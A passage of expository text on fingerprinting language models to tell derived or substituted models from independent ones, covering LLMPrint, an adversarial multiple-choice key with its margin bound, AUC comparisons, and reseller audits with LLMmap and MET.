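The largest study is by Hu and colleagues, who also propose their own fingerprint, LLMPrint. Each input asks for a random word and has a suffix that makes the source model slightly more likely to output one token of a chosen pair than the other. Both tokens must also be more likely than the rest of the vocabulary combined, or nearly so, because otherwise a small modification to the model could make a third token likely enough to hide the difference. The check compares which token is more likely on 300 such inputs. When a service returns only text, the check sends each input 100 times, for 30,000 queries in total. The threshold for declaring a match comes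 from the match rates of models known to have other origins.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 463 further-trained and 230 quantised models from five bases, including Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-8B. Using only text answers, it recognised 81% to 98% of derived models and falsely matched at most 1.5% of unrelated ones. The false match rate was also close to zero for two larger source models, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-14B. However, the unrelated models in each main test all came from four other bases. If variants of the same base behave alike, testing hundreds of them shows little more about false matches in a new model family than testing the four bases alone.

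Wu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended ones. They add a prefix that changes the source model's answer to an option that was very unlikely without it, then count how often the suspect model picks that option. This makes scoring simple but chance matches more likely, since a model guessing among four options matches a quarter of the key on average. On their 20 questions, it would match ten or more 1.4% of the time.

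They also derive how strong the prefix has to be. They measure a model's preference for the target in log-odds, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of any other result. The margin $\Gamma$ is large if the source's log-odds are at most $-\Gamma$ before the prefix and at least $\Gamma$ after it. Suppose a derived model's log-odds are at most $\epsilon_D$ lower than the source's with the prefix, and an independent model's are at most $\epsilon_I$ higher than the source's without it. Then

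$$P(\text{derived model matches}) \ge \sigma(\Gamma-\epsilon_D), \qquad P(\text{independent model matches}) \le \sigma(\epsilon_I-\Gamma)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Values of $\epsilon_D = 2.97$ and $\epsilon_I = 3.98$ covered 90% of the measured cases. With a margin of 5, a derived model in this range matches an input with a probability of at least 88%, and an independent one with at most 27%. The formula suggests making the margin as large as possible, but $\epsilon_I$ can grow with it, as the Qwen3 result shows. Wu and colleagues therefore stop optimising once the margin is sufficient.

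Four methods were compared on source models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The comparison used the AUC, which is the probability that a derived model scores higher than an independent one.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice key (Wu and colleagues) | 0.986 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.913 |
| ProFLingo | 0.888 |
| TRAP | 0.793 |

ZeroPrint compares how a model's answers respond to small changes in wording. The multiple-choice key separated the two groups perfectly for three of the four source models. But each source had only 8 to 11 independent models, too few to show that false matches are rare. The developers of the best method also ran the comparison themselves.

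An average AUC also includes thresholds that produce too many false positives to support an accusation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) therefore reports a second score that covers only false positive rates up to 5%, on a benchmark of 149 models. These models too share few origins, since they all come from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters.

Checks without adversarial keys also produce false matches. In their audit of resellers, Zhang and colleagues validated two such methods. LLMmap recognises a model from its answers to a fixed set of prompts, and MET tests whether two sets of answers follow the same distribution. A false match counts as a false negative in an audit, because the audit has failed to detect a substituted model. The false negative rates were 5.00% for LLMmap and 18.67% for MET, and the false positive rates were 3.00% and 4.67% respectively. Zhang and colleagues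 suggest that MET misses substitutes whose answers are statistically close to those of the claimed model, such as a slightly different version from the same family.
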